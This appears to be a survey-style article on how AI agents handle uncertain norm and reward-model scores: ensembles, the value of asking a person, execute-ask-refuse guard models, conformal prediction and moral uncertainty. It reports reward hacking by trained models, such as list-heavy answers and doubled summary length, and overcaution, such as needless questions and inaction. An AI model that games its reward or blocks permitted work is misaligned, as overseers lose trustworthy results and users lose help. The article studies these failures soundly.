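Some scores are averages rather than probabilities. For example, a score of 0.6 derived from the ratings that Strimling and colleagues collected might mean that nearly everyone finds a behaviour somewhat inappropriate.

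Most recent work on this problem concerns reward models, which predict what people prefer rather than what they would call wrong. A standard reward model doesn't indicate when its score is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to add a calibrated measure of uncertainty and weights each score in training accordingly. This improved calibration and reduced reward hacking on three datasets, one of them about safety. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares existing methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and examines how the model's architecture and training settings affect the estimates.

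### What each method does with a doubtful score

The table shows how four methods treat three scores, with a threshold of 0.5 and a strength of 10.

| Method | Score 0.45 | Score 0.55 | Score 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shaping | no change | −10 | −10 |
| Soft penalty | −4.5 | −5.5 | −9.5 |
| Mask | allowed | banned | banned |
| Cost with a limit | adds 0.45 | adds 0.55 | adds 0.95 |

Threshold shaping and masks ignore the norm model's uncertainty. They treat a violation score of 0.55 the same as one of 0.95, and a slight change in wording can move an action's score from 0.45 to 0.55 and get the action banned.

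If the agent must keep its total violation score under a limit, ten actions that score 0.1 count as much as one certain violation. This is reasonable if the scores are calibrated, because on average one of the ten actions will be a violation, but with poorly calibrated scores, harmless actions can use up the limit.

The soft penalty makes the most sense when the norm model's scores are calibrated. If $n$ is the probability that an action violates a norm and $\lambda$ is the penalty for a violation, then $\lambda n$ is the action's expected penalty. With the noisy classifier in Jiminy Cricket, however, a soft penalty did worse than a threshold.

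A designer can also give a signal more weight when it is clear, as Tetteh and Fleming did with CLIP's reward bonus. But a single score can't show whether people are evenly split or the model has no relevant data.

### Combining several norm models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job. If they lack data on emergency cabinets, they will probably fill the gap in different ways, so their disagreement gives a rough measure of what they don't know. Suppose three norm models give breaking the cabinet (C) scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining such scores. They worked with rewards, where the worst case is the lowest number, but for norm scores it is the highest:

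$$\text{mean: } \bar n \qquad\quad \text{worst case: } \max_i n_i \qquad\quad \text{variance-penalised: } \bar n + k\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (n_i-\bar n)^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of models and $k$ sets the weight given to their disagreement. The next table gives the value of breaking the cabinet if doing so has a task value of 7 and the penalty for a violation is 5.

| Rule | Scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | Value of C | Scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Value of C |
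|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| Variance-penalised, k = 1 | 0.66 | 3.7 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| Worst case | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 4.0 |

Waiting to pay (B) scores 0.1 and is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so the agent pays under every rule. Even the most lenient of the three scores, 0.3, would only make the cabinet option worth the same as paying.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. For norm scores it becomes

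$$\tilde n = \beta \log \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\,n_i/\beta}$$

Choosing a rule means choosing how cautious the agent should be. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the worst case. In between, the combined score is roughly the mean plus the variance divided by $2\beta$. For the cabinet, it is 0.63 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.80 with $\beta = 0.1$.

### What reward-model ensembles achieved

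Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used the models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, and used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. To imitate disagreement between annotators, they also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels reversed.

All three rules improved the final result over a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, too much selection still lowered the true score under the mean, but not under the other two rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced this decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

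Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences from real people. Their ensembles also had five members, and did better when the members were pretrained separately than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. In one summarisation test, the summary selected from many candidates beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuned ensemble and 90% with a separately pretrained one. Using the mean of the members' scores was usually the best method or close to it, and the worst-case rule was inferior overall.

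None of the ensembles stopped reward hacking when all the members made the same mistake. A chatbot trained for helpfulness began writing about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members all err in the same direction on answers unlike their training data, and so appear certain.

These were small models by current standards, but more capable ones also share errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and more accurate models do so more. If $m$ equally accurate judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

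$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. By the same formula, the four models that Strimling and colleagues tested on everyday norms were equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.1 independent models.

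*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no way of combining scores can reveal an error that every judge shares. If three norm models all give the cabinet 0.6, the correct score could be 0.6, or it could be 0.1 with all three models 0.5 too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as people's verdicts, can distinguish the two cases.

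Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules for picking one of 32 answers to a maths problem. Five of the rules combined the scores of five judges. No rule did measurably better than the plain mean, although ensembles of five judges did better than single judges. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed a modest difference between rules.

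### When is a question worth asking?

When a score is doubtful, the agent can defer, which means handing the decision to a person or a stronger judge. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 5 and each score is the probability of a violation. Paying is then worth 5.5 and breaking the cabinet is worth 7 − 0.6 × 5 = 4, so without help the agent pays.

Now suppose the agent can ask the pharmacist about the cabinet and always gets the right answer. There is a 40% chance that the pharmacist approves, which makes the cabinet worth the full 7. Otherwise the agent pays. The value before counting the cost of the question is

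$$0.4\times 7 + 0.6\times 5.5 = 6.1$$

If the penalty for asking is 0.5, asking is worth 5.6, which is more than paying is worth. If the penalty is 0.7, asking is worth only 5.4, which is less than paying, so the agent should pay without asking.

Asking about the theft would be a waste under either penalty for asking. With a score of 0.9, there is only a 10% chance of gaining 2.5 points over paying, so asking would gain an average of 0.25 points before the penalty.

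The agent gains most from asking when its two best options are close in value and the answer could change its choice. This isn't always when the score is near 0.5. If the cabinet scored 0.3, it would be worth as much as paying, and asking would gain 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, more than at any other score.

The gain from asking also depends on the pharmacist's reliability. If each answer is right only 90% of the time, the gain drops from 0.6 to 0.33, so a question with a penalty of 0.5 is no longer worth asking.

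Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", an early version of this idea by Abel and colleagues. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but it can ask a companion. Baking earns 1 if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. If both are equally likely to be right, asking first has the highest expected reward. But if the wrong choice earns nothing, an agent that can't ask does better by killing (1.5 against 0.5). Being able to ask keeps the agent from killing without checking first, but under its reward function, killing could still be the right answer.

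### Execute, ask or refuse

Most guard models for language model agents label actions safe or unsafe, so a doubtful action gets the same response as a harmful one. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter guard to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. Its training data came mostly from agents working in real office software, such as ticketing and medical records, and from existing safety benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

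Most situations that call for a question involve missing facts or permission. For example, a payment may have no amount, two files may share a name, or the agent may be relying on second-hand approval. The user can often settle these in a sentence. The guard also prompts the user before irreversible actions with a large impact, even when they seem authorised.

| Guard | Correct decisions | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked | Harmful actions refused |
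|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| Same 4B model, untrained | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |

Some of this lead is probably because the guard learned the researchers' own definition of when to ask, while the other models had only a prompt. The lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was narrower on an email service that the guard hadn't seen in training, where the guard scored 85.4% and Opus scored 80.8%.

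An operator can change how often the guard asks without retraining it. If refusing is the most likely decision, the guard refuses. Otherwise, it compares the probabilities of the other two decisions and executes the action only if

$$\frac{p_{\text{execute}}}{p_{\text{execute}}+p_{\text{ask}}} \ge \tau$$

Suppose the guard assigns a probability of 0.45 to executing, 0.35 to asking and 0.20 to refusing. The ratio of executing to executing plus asking is 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.38 for the ticketing service and 0.78 for the password manager, so the guard would act in the ticketing service but ask in the password manager. Someone still has to choose the threshold for each new setting.

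The guard also reads a short note about the user, which might say that the user has approved routine edits in advance or wants to confirm every change. On pairs of cases in which adding the note changed the right decision, Safety Sentry was 88.4% accurate without the note and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. In a separate test of 100 cases, contradictory or outdated notes lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81%.

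### Asking with a statistical guarantee

KnowNo, the method in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several actions and gives each a probability. The threshold for these probabilities comes from past situations where the right action is known, much as a shield's threshold can come from known violations.

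With 99 past situations and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest probability that the model gave to a right action. If this is 0.2, the robot keeps every action in a new situation that has a probability of at least 0.2. If only one action remains, the robot takes it, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

In the pharmacy, probabilities of 0.55 for paying, 0.35 for the cabinet and 0.10 for theft would leave two actions on the shortlist, so the robot would ask. With 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it would pay without asking. The shortlist includes the right action at least 90% of the time if new situations resemble the old ones.

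KnowNo met its targets in simulation and on real robots, and needed 10% to 24% less human help than methods without a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on people choosing correctly when the robot asks. The rule also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be or how much a question would burden someone, so the robot may interrupt a person to choose between two equally harmless options.

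### Using one answer many times

An answer is more valuable if the agent can reuse it. The question's penalty of 0.7 exceeded its expected gain of 0.6 for a single errand, but if the same answer settles a second emergency, the expected gain doubles to 1.2.

HuMAL relies on this, since it collects its feedback during training. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* reports that in tests with simulated and real human feedback, a small amount of feedback improved task performance and reduced immoral behaviour in various Jiminy Cricket games. HuMAL also avoids averaging over people who disagree, because the agent learns one person's values. But feedback from training can't supply a fact about today's patient, so the agent may still need to ask during the errand.

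### Cautious bounds on the probability of harm

When nobody is available to ask, the system can block an action unless its risk is low under every plausible explanation of the situation. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) develops the theory for bounding this risk by searching for hypotheses that are plausible given the data and predict a high probability of harm from the action.

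Suppose there are three hypotheses about the cabinet.

| Hypothesis | Plausibility | Chance that breaking it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff must give permission first | about 60% | 0.7 |
| Anyone may use it in an emergency | about 40% | 0.1 |
| The cabinet is rigged with explosives | 0.01% | 1 |

The average risk is 0.46, so a limit of 0.5 would let the agent break the glass. A strict worst-case rule would give a risk of 1 because of the explosives and block the action. A simplified version of the cautious rule could ignore hypotheses below 5% and use the highest remaining risk, 0.7, which also blocks the action. If the agent then finds a sign reading "Break glass in emergency", the first hypothesis may drop below 5%, and the highest remaining risk would fall to 0.1.

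The bound is reliable only if the true hypothesis is among those considered. Calculating the bound for a large neural network, which could represent an enormous number of hypotheses, remains an open problem.

### When the doubt is about morality

More facts won't settle a disagreement about which moral theory is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) give each theory a credence, or degree of belief, and use small simulated versions of the trolley problem to test ways of combining the theories' judgements.

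In one version, a trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can push a large man into its path, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as especially bad. The table assumes a group of ten and equal credence in the two theories.

| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
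|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | **−1** | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | **0** |
| Average | −2.5 | **−1.5** | −5 |
| Average with deontological scores × 10 | −20.5 | −6 | **−5** |

The simplest rule is to pick the action with the best average score across moral theories. But multiplying one theory's scores by ten can change the choice, even though that theory's ranking of the actions and the ratios between its scores stay the same. Nobody knows how to convert utilitarian points into deontological ones. *Patronus* has a similar problem because its weighted moral profiles assume that a point of harm and a point of disloyalty are comparable.

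Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried two voting methods. In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes to spend on the options it prefers, and the votes are weighted by credence. The scale of the scores no longer matters, but the agent never diverted the trolley, because the theory with more credence spent all its votes on its favourite option. The number of people in danger also made no difference in a single decision.

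Variance voting instead divides each theory's preferences by how much they typically vary. This led the agent to divert the trolley when the credences were similar. However, adding an option that both theories reject can change the result. When the researchers added a "doomsday" button, the agent in many cases switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The button made the utilitarian scores vary much more, so the difference between harming one person and harming several counted for less. A text-game agent could run into the same problem whenever its list contains an absurd command.

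Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule that doesn't use chance, respects unanimous preferences, and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter decide everything.

Knoks and Slavkovik object to mixing moral and task rewards in one number, though they don't propose a decision rule. Their example is a Pac-Man agent by Noothigattu and colleagues that learned not to eat ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral, because its "ethical" policy came from rewards that combined game points with the penalty for eating ghosts. They prefer several separate moral rewards, which make it possible to explain what counted for and against an action. They also criticise ranking moral values in a fixed order, because a promise may matter more than someone's welfare in one situation and less in another.

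### What caution costs

Waiting for an answer can use up the benefit of asking. If the cabinet's task value drops from 7 to 6 while the pharmacist thinks, the gain from asking falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. Chen and colleagues point to research on alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings start approving them without reading. If the pharmacist approves everything, asking about the cabinet leads to an action worth 4, or 3.5 after subtracting 0.5 for the question, so the agent would have done better to pay without asking. Safety Sentry's error rate of 5% means one needless question in 20 harmless steps, but on the unfamiliar email service the rate was 16.5%, or more than three in 20.

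Worst-case rules get stricter with every model added. If each of ten norm models wrongly flags 5% of acceptable actions and their errors are independent, at least one model will flag about 40% of acceptable actions. Shared errors would lower that figure, but they also make the extra models less useful.

An agent that avoids every doubtful action may end up doing nothing, which can be the most harmful choice. The norm models may all score "I leave the shop" near zero because it sounds innocent, even though the patient goes without medicine. The system can reduce this bias by describing inaction as fully as any other option. "I leave without the medicine while the patient is unconscious" would probably score much worse than breaking the glass.
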